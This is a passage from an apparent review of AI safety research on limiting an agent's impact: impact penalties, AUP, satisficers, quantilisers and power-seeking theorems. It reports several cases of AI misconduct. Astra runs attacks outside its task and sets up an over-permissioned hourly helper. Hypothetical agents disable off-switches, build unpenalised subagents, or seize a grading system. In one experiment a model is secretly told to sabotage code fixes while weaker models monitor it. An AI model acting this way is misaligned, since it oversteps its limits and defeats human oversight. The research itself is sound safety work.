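Astra reached further than Sol in AISI's test but less far in OpenAI's tests, so ability alone does not determine reach. The published figures do not show how much of either result came from optimisation strength. The two models differ in ability and training, and perhaps in how strongly they optimise. The tests also differ in what the models were allowed to do, how clearly the limits were stated and whether anyone would answer the models' questions.

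Autonomy and permissions are easier to study because testers can change them without changing the model. Astra's attacks fell thirtyfold when testers ruled out the internet more explicitly, and the confirmation policy more than halved Sol's bad outcomes. Each model's abilities and task stayed the same. These are the clearest causal results in the recent evidence, and both concern limits on action rather than on optimisation.

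Optimisation strength is harder to isolate. The natural method is to give one model more time or computing power, but AISI has found that raising the computing limit also changes what agents can do. An agent with a larger budget may go outside its task because it is trying harder or because it is now able to. Encouraging a model within a fixed budget, as Everitt and colleagues did when they told one to "really go for it", changes effort without adding computing power. But it may also change how the model interprets its permissions, since an agent told to do whatever it takes might reasonably think that more is allowed.

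A better experiment would use one model, one budget and one explicit list of permitted targets, and vary only the reward for success or the strength of the encouragement. The testers would record both failed and successful attempts to leave the task, so that an agent that tried to leave and failed would not be mistaken for a restrained one. They would also measure performance on the task itself, to check that the greater reward or encouragement had made the agent optimise harder.

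## Penalising impact

An impact penalty is meant to work without a list of what is out of bounds for the agent. Such a list would cover the internet, for example, only if someone had thought to include it. Under the penalty, the agent loses reward for changing the world, including parts that its designers never mentioned, so it has a reason to leave alone whatever its task does not require.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give a form that covers most proposals. At each step the agent receives

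$$r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\, d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows the agent's action, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state we compare it with. The deviation measure $d$ turns the difference between the two states into a number, and the weight λ sets how much that number counts relative to the task reward.

Two of their examples show why they prefer a penalty to a ban. An agent crossing a room can save a few steps by walking through a vase, and an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. A ban on irreversible actions protects the vase but also rules out the omelette. With a suitable λ, the penalty outweighs the few steps saved but not the value of the omelette.

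The task reward also needs a limit. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, cap the utility an AI can get from its task but not the penalty. Without that cap, an AI that valued every extra paperclip could accept a huge penalty in exchange for enough paperclips.

### Choosing a baseline

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started, which works if only the agent changes anything. But in a restaurant that a robot has to cross, a conveyor belt might be carrying a plate of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can never return to its starting state. A robot that loses reward for this has a reason to take the plate off the belt, although the sushi has nothing to do with its task. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, and others call it clinginess.

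The inaction baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. The customer would still eat the sushi, so the robot has no reason to interfere. However, this baseline can lead an agent to undo its own good work, such as by relighting a barn fire it has put out. This is called offsetting. Suppose a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the robot, so the robot is penalised for every step on which the vase is intact. After collecting its reward, it can avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt.

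The stepwise inaction baseline compares the agent's latest action with doing nothing at that step. The robot is penalised only once for rescuing the vase. At the next step the vase is safe whether or not the robot acts, so putting it back would be a new change with its own penalty.

| Baseline | What the agent's world is compared with | Main bad incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Preventing other people's changes |
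| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Undoing the task's benefits |
| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped its latest action | Ignoring delayed harm |

An impact penalty can miss delayed harm because the harm can become part of the baseline before it happens. If a robot puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact at the next step. By the time it breaks, it would have broken even if the robot had done nothing after putting it there. Designers can deal with this by predicting what follows from each action and from waiting, and comparing the two futures.

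This prediction does not prevent every side effect. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, describe an agent that opens a door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The agent is penalised for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once outside, it treats the breakage as the default outcome, so it gains nothing by closing the door. With the inaction baseline it would close the door, because the vase would have survived if the agent had stayed at home. Removing the incentive to undo good work therefore also leaves the agent with no reason to prevent harm it has already set in motion.

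"Doing nothing" may be a poor baseline. If a robot driving a car on a winding road stopped steering, the car would crash. The robot is therefore not penalised for spilling coffee over the seats while driving, because the coffee would have spilled in the crash anyway. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but that requires designers to define sensible default behaviour separately for each job.

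### Tracking chosen variables

Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with one in which the AI never started. To make this a real possibility, they imagine sending the start signal through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. The comparison is still awkward, because people whose AI failed to start would probably try again.

Let $X$ be the event that the signal gets through and $\neg X$ the event that it does not. Designers choose a large number of variables, and $V_w$ is the list of values these variables have in a possible world $w$. One version of the penalty is

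$$R = \max_w \left|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\right|$$

Their suggested variables include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They expect to need millions or billions of such variables, so that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them. The AI estimates the probabilities itself, so nobody has to measure the variables.

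This approach deals with chaos in two ways. The variables leave out details such as the position of each atom, and the formula compares probabilities instead of actual outcomes. Suppose an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for Alice, who wins. If the AI could not have predicted this, its breakfast barely changed Alice's chance of winning, so the penalty stays small. The formula is therefore meant to penalise an AI for steering events, not for disturbing them unpredictably.

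Taking the maximum makes the formula much less strict than it looks. Suppose there are 20 binary variables, and without the AI all of the roughly one million combinations are equally likely. If the AI fixes one variable at 1, it doubles the probability of half the combinations and rules out the rest. Each combination's probability changes by only about one in a million, so $R$ is about 0.000001, even though the AI controls that variable completely. If it fixes ten variables, $R$ is still only about 0.001.

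Summing the differences over all combinations and halving the total would give 0.5 for one fixed variable and 0.999 for ten. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" versions of the maximum but do not choose one. KL divergence would be hard to use instead, because it is infinite if the comparison includes the start signal itself.

The penalty also depends on which variables are tracked, because an AI can change anything they don't reflect without being penalised. A very powerful AI might even take over the world and then set every tracked variable to its expected value, much as Arbital's imaginary weather controller cancels its own effects. Armstrong and Levinstein accept this possibility, and intend the penalty to deter an AI before it gains that much power.

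### Measuring lost options

Other measures compare what the agent could still do. The reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$ is

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi E\left[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. If γ is 1, it is simply the chance of ever arriving.

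We could penalise the agent whenever it makes the baseline state harder to reach. But if that state is already out of reach, further damage costs nothing, so breaking a hundred vases carries the same penalty as breaking one. Relative reachability solves this by averaging the loss over all states in the set $\mathcal{S}$:

$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{S}} \max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big)$$

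Each additional broken vase puts more states out of reach and adds to the penalty.

Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals, which it does not pursue but whose attainability it tries not to change. Its reward is

$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

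where $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $Q_i(s,a)$ is the best return that the agent could get on auxiliary goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now. The denominator stops the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards. Designers do not need to know which side effects they dislike, provided that those side effects change how well the agent could achieve some of the auxiliary goals.

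Unlike relative reachability, AUP counts gains as well as losses in what an agent can achieve. It counts gains because an agent that expects its operators to switch it off can keep its options open by disabling the off-switch. This increases what the agent can achieve compared with being switched off, so a penalty that covers only losses would not discourage disabling the switch. AUP therefore discourages an agent from gaining POWER as well as from losing it.

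The future-tasks approach starts from the reason people mind side effects, which is that they may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add a bonus for the ability to carry out possible later tasks:

$$r_{aux}(s) = \beta\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,E\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

$F(i)$ is the probability of future task $i$, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it. The weight β sets how much future tasks matter. $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before that.

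On its own, this bonus would bring back interference, because somebody might ask for the sushi later. The researchers therefore imagine a second agent that has been idle since the start. The real agent gets credit for a future task only when both agents have reached its goal, so the number of steps that counts is the slower agent's. The real agent gains nothing by saving the sushi, because the idle agent could not have used it. In a world without randomness, this gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability, and the researchers prove that the agent has no reason to interfere.

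### A worked example with a vase

Suppose a floor has two rows of three squares. The top row contains the agent, a vase and the goal, in that order, and the bottom row is empty. The agent gets 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 point per move. Without a penalty for impact, it breaks the vase, because walking through the vase takes two moves and scores 8, while going around takes four and scores 6.

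This small world has 11 states. While the vase is intact, the agent can be on any of the five other squares. Once the vase is broken, it can be on any of the six. With γ at 1, the agent can reach all 11 states as long as the vase is intact but only six after breaking it, so the relative reachability penalty for breaking it is 5/11. With the stepwise baseline, the agent pays once and goes around if

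$$8 - \tfrac{5}{11}\lambda < 6$$

which means λ must be above 4.4. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent pays on both the vase square and the goal square, so any λ above 2.2 is enough. The future-tasks bonus is worth β at the end if the vase is intact and 6β/11 if it is broken, so β must also be above 4.4.

AUP depends on which auxiliary goals the designers choose. Suppose there are two, with a discount factor of 0.9, and for simplicity the penalty is the average change in their value, without rescaling. One goal gives a point for every step on which the vase is intact, so it is worth 10 until the vase breaks and 0 afterwards. The other gives a point for every step that the agent spends on the goal square, and is worth $10 \times 0.9^n$ when the agent is $n$ moves away.

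| Plan | Task score | Penalty, vase goal only | Penalty, position goal only | Penalty, both averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk through the vase | 8 | 10 | 1.90 | 5.95 |
| Go around | 6 | 0 | 3.52 | 1.76 |
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalties are for λ = 1. With both auxiliary goals, the agent breaks the vase if λ is below about 0.48, goes around it if λ is between 0.48 and 3.4, and stays put if λ is above 3.4. With the position goal alone, the agent never goes around. The longer route incurs a larger penalty because it involves more movement, so AUP gives the agent another reason to walk through the vase.

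Starting with a high λ and slowly reducing it until the agent does something useful may not lead designers to a safe value. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that designers could spend a million steps in the range where the agent does nothing, then jump past the safe range into the dangerous one on the next step. They also doubt that a safe range always exists.

### Results in small gridworlds

Researchers first tested these ideas in simple gridworlds like this one. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 episodes with different combinations of baseline and deviation measure, and the results matched the predicted incentives. Agents using relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt when the baseline was the starting state. Several versions with the inaction baseline rescued the vase and then put it back. Relative reachability and attainable utility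 both did well in all three main tests when combined with the stepwise baseline.

However, the researchers chose each penalty weight using a performance score that included the side effects they wanted to avoid. Designers of a real system would not have this score, because they would not know all the side effects in advance.

In *Conservative Agency*, Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, changing one design choice at a time. In the table, "crate" means not pushing a crate into a corner, "person" means not bumping into someone, "off-switch" means leaving the switch alone, "vase" means not undoing a rescue, and "pallet" means not stopping a pallet on its way to a person.

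| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, stepwise baseline | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |

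The version that passed every test used a perfect model of the world to look ahead. A version that learned without such a model failed the off-switch test because it compared only the immediate results of acting and waiting.

As few as five randomly generated auxiliary goals could be enough. Turner and colleagues explain that the agent's ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with its ability to achieve others, so a few random goals can stand in for the one that designers forgot. They also found that the agent never finished the task if λ was above 1. Reaching the target square ended the episode, which left the agent unable to achieve any of the auxiliary goals, so it received a reward of 1 and a penalty of λ.

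The future-tasks agents also did well. In one test, an agent had to collect coins while leaving the boxes around it movable. With two boxes, an agent without a bonus caused two side effects per episode, and the exact future-tasks bonus reduced this to zero. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory, but a neural-network approximation reduced side effects from three per episode to about one.

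### AUP in SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test and noted that reachability and AUP measures needed more research before they could work in large, changing environments. SafeLife turns Conway's Game of Life into a video game. Each cell on a grid is alive or dead, and its neighbours determine whether it is alive at the next step. An agent moves through the grid, creating or destroying cells, and can disrupt a moving pattern just by approaching it.

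In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) gave agents points for building grey patterns or removing red cells. Green cells did not affect the reward, so the researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end of each game with how they would have developed without the agent.

The agent could not consider every possible goal in an environment with billions of states, so the researchers gave it one auxiliary goal. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning to obtain this reward, and then trained on the real task with the AUP penalty. The comparison agent used the same training algorithm, PPO, without a penalty.

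| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's task reward compared with PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |

A simpler agent received a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. In the three tasks without random new cells, it avoided side effects about as well as AUP or better, though it earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, it moved erratically and usually earned nothing. The starting state was a poor baseline because, as in the sushi restaurant, the world changed by itself.

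These results were a large step up from those in gridworlds with a few dozen states, but choosing λ was still a problem for AUP. The main experiments raised it gradually to 0.1. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving. The main tests also used the same environments in which the agents had trained, and the score covered only green cells.

### Adjusting the penalty during use

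In May 2026 Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, proposed a way to choose λ automatically. Their method replaces AUP's auxiliary goals with any set of scores, such as ratings by weaker AI models that act as overseers. The penalty for an action is

$$\Delta(s,a) = \sum_i \left|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\right|$$

where $q_i$ is one overseer's score and $a_0$ is a cautious default action, such as handing the decision to a person. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of its own utility minus $\lambda\Delta$. The overseers do not have to agree on the best action. A proposal becomes costly if their scores for it differ from their scores for the default.

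After each action, the system updates λ:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the harm observed, from 0 to 1, α is the average harm the operators will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If α is 0.05 and η is 0.3, a fully harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so λ ends where it started if one action in 20 is fully harmful and the rest are harmless.

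This leads to a guarantee. If we add up all the updates, the average harm over $T$ actions equals $\alpha + (\lambda_T - \lambda_0)/(\eta T)$. But λ can't keep rising, because above some threshold $\bar\lambda$ the agent always chooses the default action, which the method assumes is harmless. It follows that

$$\text{average harm} \le \alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{T}$$

Suppose the threshold is 3, λ starts at 0 and η is 0.3. The average harm can then exceed the target by at most 3.7 percentage points after 300 actions and 0.37 after 3,000. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations that the agent faces. However, it requires that someone observes the harm from each action and that every action except the default carries some penalty. Overman and Bayati prove weaker guarantees for noisy or delayed observations.

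The researchers tested the method on 300 software problems from a benchmark called SWE-bench Lite. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three fixes, one each with a small, medium and large amount of work. The fix that took the least work was the default. In about half the cases, the researchers secretly told the model to plant a security flaw in the fix that took the most work. Ten separate runs of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated each fix after seeing it alongside four random files from the project.

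The last column of the table is a comparison calculated from the published rates. It gives the expected result of ignoring the overseers and choosing at random between the fixes with the least and most work. The odds are set to produce the same share of planted flaws.

| Rule for choosing a fix | Fixes with a planted flaw | Problems solved | Problems solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the least work | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
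| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Always the most work | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

The method kept the rate of planted flaws close to its targets, as promised. But it solved at most 1.2 percentage points more problems than random choice, or fewer than four extra problems out of 300. The overseers seem to have helped little in telling good fixes from sabotaged ones. Most of the safety came from using the riskiest fix less often.

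The method did adapt well when conditions changed. In another test, the share of sabotaged fixes jumped from 20 to 80 per cent partway through. With a target of 5 per cent, the method let through 6.1 per cent during the dangerous period, while a majority vote with an adjustable threshold let through 18.2 per cent.

Results from two of the Machiavelli text games were mixed. In one, a target of 15 per cent reduced ethical violations from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent without lowering the agent's score. In the other, a target of 10 per cent reduced them from 30 to 8.2 per cent, but the score fell by about a quarter.

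Overman and Bayati also compared their adjustable method with AUP at a fixed λ in a gridworld where the number of animals an agent might harm changed with the seasons. The two methods had nearly equal rates of harm, but the adjustable one earned a reward of 70 and the fixed one 62. The adjustable agent took more risks in winter, when animals were scarce. In one matched winter run, it visited 36 squares instead of 19 but also did more harm.

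Automatic adjustment removes the need to guess λ, but it responds only to harm that someone recognises afterwards, whereas AUP was meant to prevent side effects that nobody had thought of. It also controls an average, which is little help against a single catastrophe, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it is poorly suited to extremely rare disasters.

### Effects through other agents

An agent can also have a large effect by getting others to act. Measures based on the agent's own options have a weakness here, known as the subagent problem, which the researcher Stuart Armstrong examined in a 2020 post.

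Suppose an AUP agent in a factory builds a second robot with the same task but no penalty. AUP measures what the first agent could achieve, so the second robot can take over the factory while keeping the penalty low by holding those abilities steady. It can lock the first agent in a room for a while if its work would give that agent more options, or help the agent if its work would take options away. With a stepwise baseline, the second robot also becomes part of the default course of events as soon as it exists, because it will keep working whatever the first agent does next.

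OpenAI's Astra did something much milder when it set up a helper that ran every hour and gave it more permissions than the job required. Most of what such a helper does happens after the agent's own action is over, though Astra was not trying to get around an impact penalty.

Armstrong and Levinstein's measure deals with this better in principle, because it compares the whole world with one in which the AI never started. If the second robot takes over a factory, the tracked variables should show it. But this strictness causes trouble when the other agents are people. News that an AI had done anything useful might spread and influence economic policy or later AI research. The AI might then have no middle option between doing nothing and having a large impact.

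Several AIs can also have a large effect together even if each has a small one. Armstrong and Levinstein give a beneficial example in a thought experiment where two AIs aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One calculates the horizontal aim and the other the vertical aim. Each plans as though the other were switched off, in which case the laser would miss and the AI's own impact would be small, but together they hit the asteroid. Many AIs could also cause a large harm that nobody planned if each contributed a little to it.

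*Low impact agency* (2023), a review of this research, concludes that low impact is hard even to define and warns against oversimplifying the problem.

### The cost to usefulness

According to Turner and colleagues' SafeLife paper, Wainwright and Eckersley, who created SafeLife, speculated that avoiding side effects must reduce performance on the main task. Turner and colleagues reply that this may be true of perfect optimisers but not necessarily of agents that learn. A perfect optimiser already gets the highest possible task reward, so a penalty cannot raise it. PPO fell short of the best possible play, which left room for AUP to earn 11 per cent more reward in one task. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty also helped the agent learn. Such gains should become rarer as agents get better at their tasks.

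How much usefulness an agent loses under a penalty depends largely on what else it can do. In the vase example, the agent lost 2 points by going around. If we remove the bottom row, the vase blocks the only route. With both auxiliary goals, the agent then breaks the vase if λ is below about 1.3 and stays put if λ is higher, so no value of λ gets it to the goal with the vase intact.

A stronger optimiser may find an easier way to keep the same penalty low. But it is also better at finding changes that the penalty does not cover, including changes it can make through a second robot. A penalty is therefore most useful when the agent can find harmless ways to reach its goal more easily than it can find gaps in what the penalty measures.

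Some tasks are valuable only because they change a great deal. For these, designers need to exempt the change they want while limiting everything else. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals, an AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks. If the AI fails to start, a random process picks the stock instead. The owners make an announcement if the chosen stock turns out to be the best. The penalty compares only worlds with that announcement, some in which the AI recommended the stock and some in which the random process happened to pick it. The AI can raise the chance of picking the best stock from 1 in 1,000 to nearly 1, almost 10 bits of steering, but it has a reason to leave the rest of the world as it would have been after a lucky random choice.

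In theory, this limits the AI's reach without making it less useful. But it works only if the penalty can detect changes elsewhere and the result could plausibly have happened without the AI. For example, a random choice can occasionally pick the best stock, but it is very unlikely to produce a new cancer drug.

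## Optimising less: satisficers and quantilisers

Since a strong optimiser may find changes that an impact penalty misses, another approach is to limit how hard the agent optimises. An agent that settles for a good enough plan may never reach the strange plans that only an exhaustive search would find, so designers don't have to list or measure the damage those plans would do.

In *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), the economist Herbert Simon described an imaginary creature that wanders among scattered heaps of food. It can see only a few steps ahead and walks to the first heap it sees. It can survive without comparing heaps. Simon called this behaviour "satisficing", and he thought that real animals and people, who have limited time and foresight, behave more like this creature than like maximisers.

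### Three kinds of satisficer

Researchers use "satisficer" for at least three decision rules:

- A stopping satisficer considers options one at a time and takes the first that reaches its threshold.
- A random satisficer finds all the options that reach the threshold and picks one of them at random.
- A capped maximiser takes the option with the highest expected utility, but its utility stops rising above a certain level.

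We can try each rule on the cauldron, with a threshold of 0.99. Filling the cauldron succeeds with probability 0.999, and flooding the workshop as well raises this to 0.99999, so both plans meet the threshold.

A stopping satisficer's choice depends on the order in which it thinks of plans. If the broom thinks of the bucket first, it fills the cauldron and stops. Extra computing time then makes no difference, which is an improvement on a maximiser. But the rule doesn't favour modest plans. If the broom gets its ideas from a planning program that lists the most reliable plans first, it will accept the flood. A higher threshold can have the same effect. At 0.9999, the bucket plan no longer meets the threshold, and the broom keeps searching until it thinks of something more drastic.

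A stopping satisficer might also accept a plan to build a maximiser. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) calls this an obvious objection to satisficing, because maximising is an extremely effective way to reach a threshold.

A random satisficer can do worse. Suppose the broom can combine filling the cauldron with any combination of ten drastic safeguards, such as flooding the room or bricking up the door. If all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 resulting plans pass the threshold, only one leaves the rest of the workshop alone, and the broom adopts five safeguards on average. But this result depends on how we count plans. If we treat every choice of bucket and every route across the room as a separate plan, harmless plans may be in the majority.

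Random choice works well when most acceptable options are harmless. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) describes an agent whose reward readings are wrong in some states. The agent explores every state, picks one at random from those with a reading above a threshold, and stays there. If 200 of the states above the threshold really have a high reward and 10 only appear to, the agent ends up in one of those 10 about 5 per cent of the time. A maximiser would always end up in one of them if the highest reading were false.

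The capped maximiser floods the workshop. The broom's utility already has a cap, because a full cauldron is worth 1 and nothing is worth more. Lowering the cap to 0.99 multiplies the value of every plan by 0.99, so the flood still ranks highest. The broom has no reason to seek more than a full cauldron, but it still has a reason to make a full cauldron more certain.

Designers could cap expected utility instead, so that every plan above 0.99 counts as 0.99. The bucket and the flood then tie, and the broom needs another rule to choose between them. If that rule is "take the plan with the least impact", the designers still need an impact measure.

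### Satisficers and power

Turner and Tadepalli argue in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that satisficing isn't a way to avoid power-seeking. The original theorems about power-seeking covered only agents that choose optimally, which left open the possibility that satisficers would avoid it.

They use the video game Pac-Man as an example. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost eats him. If he goes right, he can end the game with either a cherry or an apple. We can assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in six ways. A maximiser prefers death in two of them and fruit in four.

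What matters, according to Turner and Tadepalli, is that someone can redirect the agent by changing its settings, such as its utility function. Let $f(X \mid \theta)$ be the probability that an agent with settings $\theta$ brings about an outcome in the set $X$. The agent is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ in $n$ ways if, for all settings that favour $A$, there are $n$ ways of swapping utilities between outcomes that each make it favour $B$. No two of these swaps may produce the same settings. The theorem then says that

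$$\#\{\theta : f(B\mid\theta) > f(A\mid\theta)\} \;\ge\; n \times \#\{\theta : f(A\mid\theta) > f(B\mid\theta)\}$$

where # means "the number of" and both counts cover every way of reassigning the same utilities. The proof is a matter of counting. Each setting that favours $A$ has $n$ partners that favour $B$, and no partner belongs to two settings, so there must be at least $n$ times as many. In Pac-Man, $n$ is 2, because we can swap the utility of death with that of the cherry or the apple.

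Now suppose Pac-Man is a random satisficer with a threshold of 3, so the outcomes worth 10 and 5 are acceptable. In two of the six assignments, death is worth 0 and he always survives. In the other four, death and one of the fruits are acceptable, so he survives half the time. Averaged over the six assignments, he survives two-thirds of the time, and no assignment makes death more likely than survival.

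But a maximiser also survives in two thirds of the assignments. So do an agent that picks an outcome at random and one that always picks the worst outcome, because there are more ways to end the game alive than dead. The theorem therefore shows that satisficing doesn't remove the tendency to keep options open, but it gives no reason to think that optimising harder strengthens it.

Ability does matter. A Pac-Man that moves at random soon gets eaten, while one that picks a final outcome at random and then skilfully brings it about usually has to stay alive first. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination.

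Turner and Tadepalli also discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player explores a temple. An early learning algorithm, DQN, never gets out of the first room, so no reward placed elsewhere can change what it does. A better algorithm might be able to explore three more rooms. It could then take a key from the first room and stay there, or leave to fetch a sword. If it stays because the key is worth more, swapping the two values makes it leave. They expect better training algorithms to be easier to retarget in this way, and so to produce agents that gain power under most reward functions.

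They acknowledge that none of this proves anyone will build an AI that seeks power over people. The results are no cause for concern if the AI's goals match human interests, and they don't apply if its decisions aren't retargetable. For example, a program that always makes the same move ignores its utility function, and an agent that only imitates people is hard to redirect by changing a utility function. Thorstad's objection to predicting behaviour by counting reassignments still holds.

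### Aspirations instead of maxima

The mathematician Jobst Heitzig and his colleagues want to remove maximisation from agent design altogether. Heitzig argues that nobody can define human welfare precisely enough for a powerful agent to maximise it safely, so powerful agents should not maximise anything. He considers avoiding maximisation necessary for safety but not sufficient.

In their approach, the operator of an agent in a Markov decision process specifies an aspiration, an interval for the expected return. The learning algorithm then looks for any policy whose expected return falls inside that interval. Unlike a satisficer's threshold, the interval also has an upper limit.

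Suppose the broom's aspiration is an expected return between 0.98 and 0.99. Always filling the cauldron gives 0.999, which is too high. The broom could fill it with probability 0.986 and otherwise do nothing, for an expected return of 0.985. It would then deliberately leave the cauldron empty about once in 70 attempts, so it would have no reason to guard against evaporation. But flooding the workshop with probability 0.986 also gives an expected return inside the interval. The aspiration removes the incentive to flood the workshop but still permits it, so the designers need a way to choose among acceptable policies.

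One objection is that the idea of a non-optimising agent is incoherent, since we can describe any consistent agent as maximising some utility function. Heitzig replies that we can do this for any program, by defining a function that equals 1 for the output the program gives and 0 for all others, but that doesn't mean the program found its output by searching for the maximum. His reply is convincing because the danger to the workshop comes from a search that might turn up the flood, and we can describe the broom's behaviour as maximising something afterwards even if it never ran such a search.

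A more serious objection is that conflicting goals cause the trouble, whether or not the agent maximises. An agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips may still have a reason to get rid of people who would switch it off. The same problem arises for an agent that aspires to an expected return within an interval, because being switched off would take the expected return below that interval. Heitzig replies that it matters how much of the world the agent uses, since people might survive an agent that turns a tenth of the world into paperclips, but not one that uses all of it.

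### Giving an agent what it wants

A recent proposal changes the agent's circumstances rather than its decision rule. Training may give an AI unintended preferences that take few resources to satisfy, such as wanting a high score from whatever grades its work. If the AI can only get that score by cheating, its developers have created a conflict they could have avoided. They could find out what the AI wants by offering it choices between gambles. They would then give it nearly all of what it wants on every task, plus a small bonus for good work, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control.

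Suppose a top score is worth 1 to an AI and being caught is worth 0. If honest work earns it 0.3 on average, taking control of the grading system is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above 30 per cent. Now suppose the developers promise it 0.99, and it is 80 per cent sure they will keep their word. Taking control is then worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 79 per cent. The AI still prefers 1 to 0.99, just as the broom prefers 0.99999 to 0.999, but it now loses much more if it is caught.

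The proposal lists several problems with its own approach. An AI might also have hidden ambitious goals, which could influence its behaviour more once its easily satisfied ones are met. It might become lazy if the score was its reason to keep working after its code had failed ten tests. It might not believe the offer, or might not say what it wants. In an informal trial, Claude Opus 4.6 generally denied having preferences of its own. It reluctantly chose a charity donation in one of two attempts and refused to choose in the other. Finally, the approach would probably not restrain AIs vastly more powerful than people.

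A related idea is to train AIs to care less about each additional unit of resources. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* describes an AI that would rather have $40 for certain than an even chance of $100 or nothing. If such an AI turned out to have bad goals, people might be able to pay it not to rebel.

This deterrent also weakens as the AI gets stronger. Suppose an AI's utility is the square root of the resources it controls, and a successful rebellion would give it 10,000 units. If the rebellion has a 10 per cent chance of success, its expected utility is 10, so a guaranteed 100 units is enough to prevent it. An AI that valued every unit equally would need 1,000. But if the chance of success rises to 90 per cent, even the risk-averse AI would need 8,100.

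### Quantilisers and their bound

All these designs limit what the agent wants or how much of it is enough. A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed while she was a researcher at MIRI, limits how far the agent can depart from behaviour that people already trust. It works in four steps:

1. Start with a trusted distribution $Q$ over actions, such as how often people would take each one.
2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
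3. Keep the best actions, down to the point where their probabilities under $Q$ add up to $q$.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to its probability under $Q$.

The quantiliser's own distribution $P_q$ is therefore

$$P_q(a) = \begin{cases} Q(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the top fraction } q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An action that straddles the cut-off gets whatever probability is left over. With $q = 1$, the agent imitates the trusted distribution $Q$. As $q$ shrinks towards zero, the agent becomes a maximiser that only takes actions with non-zero probability under $Q$.

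No action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under $Q$. Now let $c(a)$ be any cost of action $a$ that is never negative. Then

$$\sum_a P_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{Q(a)}{q}\,c(a) \;=\; \frac{1}{q}\,E_Q[c]$$

so the quantiliser's expected cost is at most $1/q$ times that of the trusted distribution. Designers don't have to know what the cost is. The bound covers damage that nobody has thought of, provided the trusted distribution rarely causes it.

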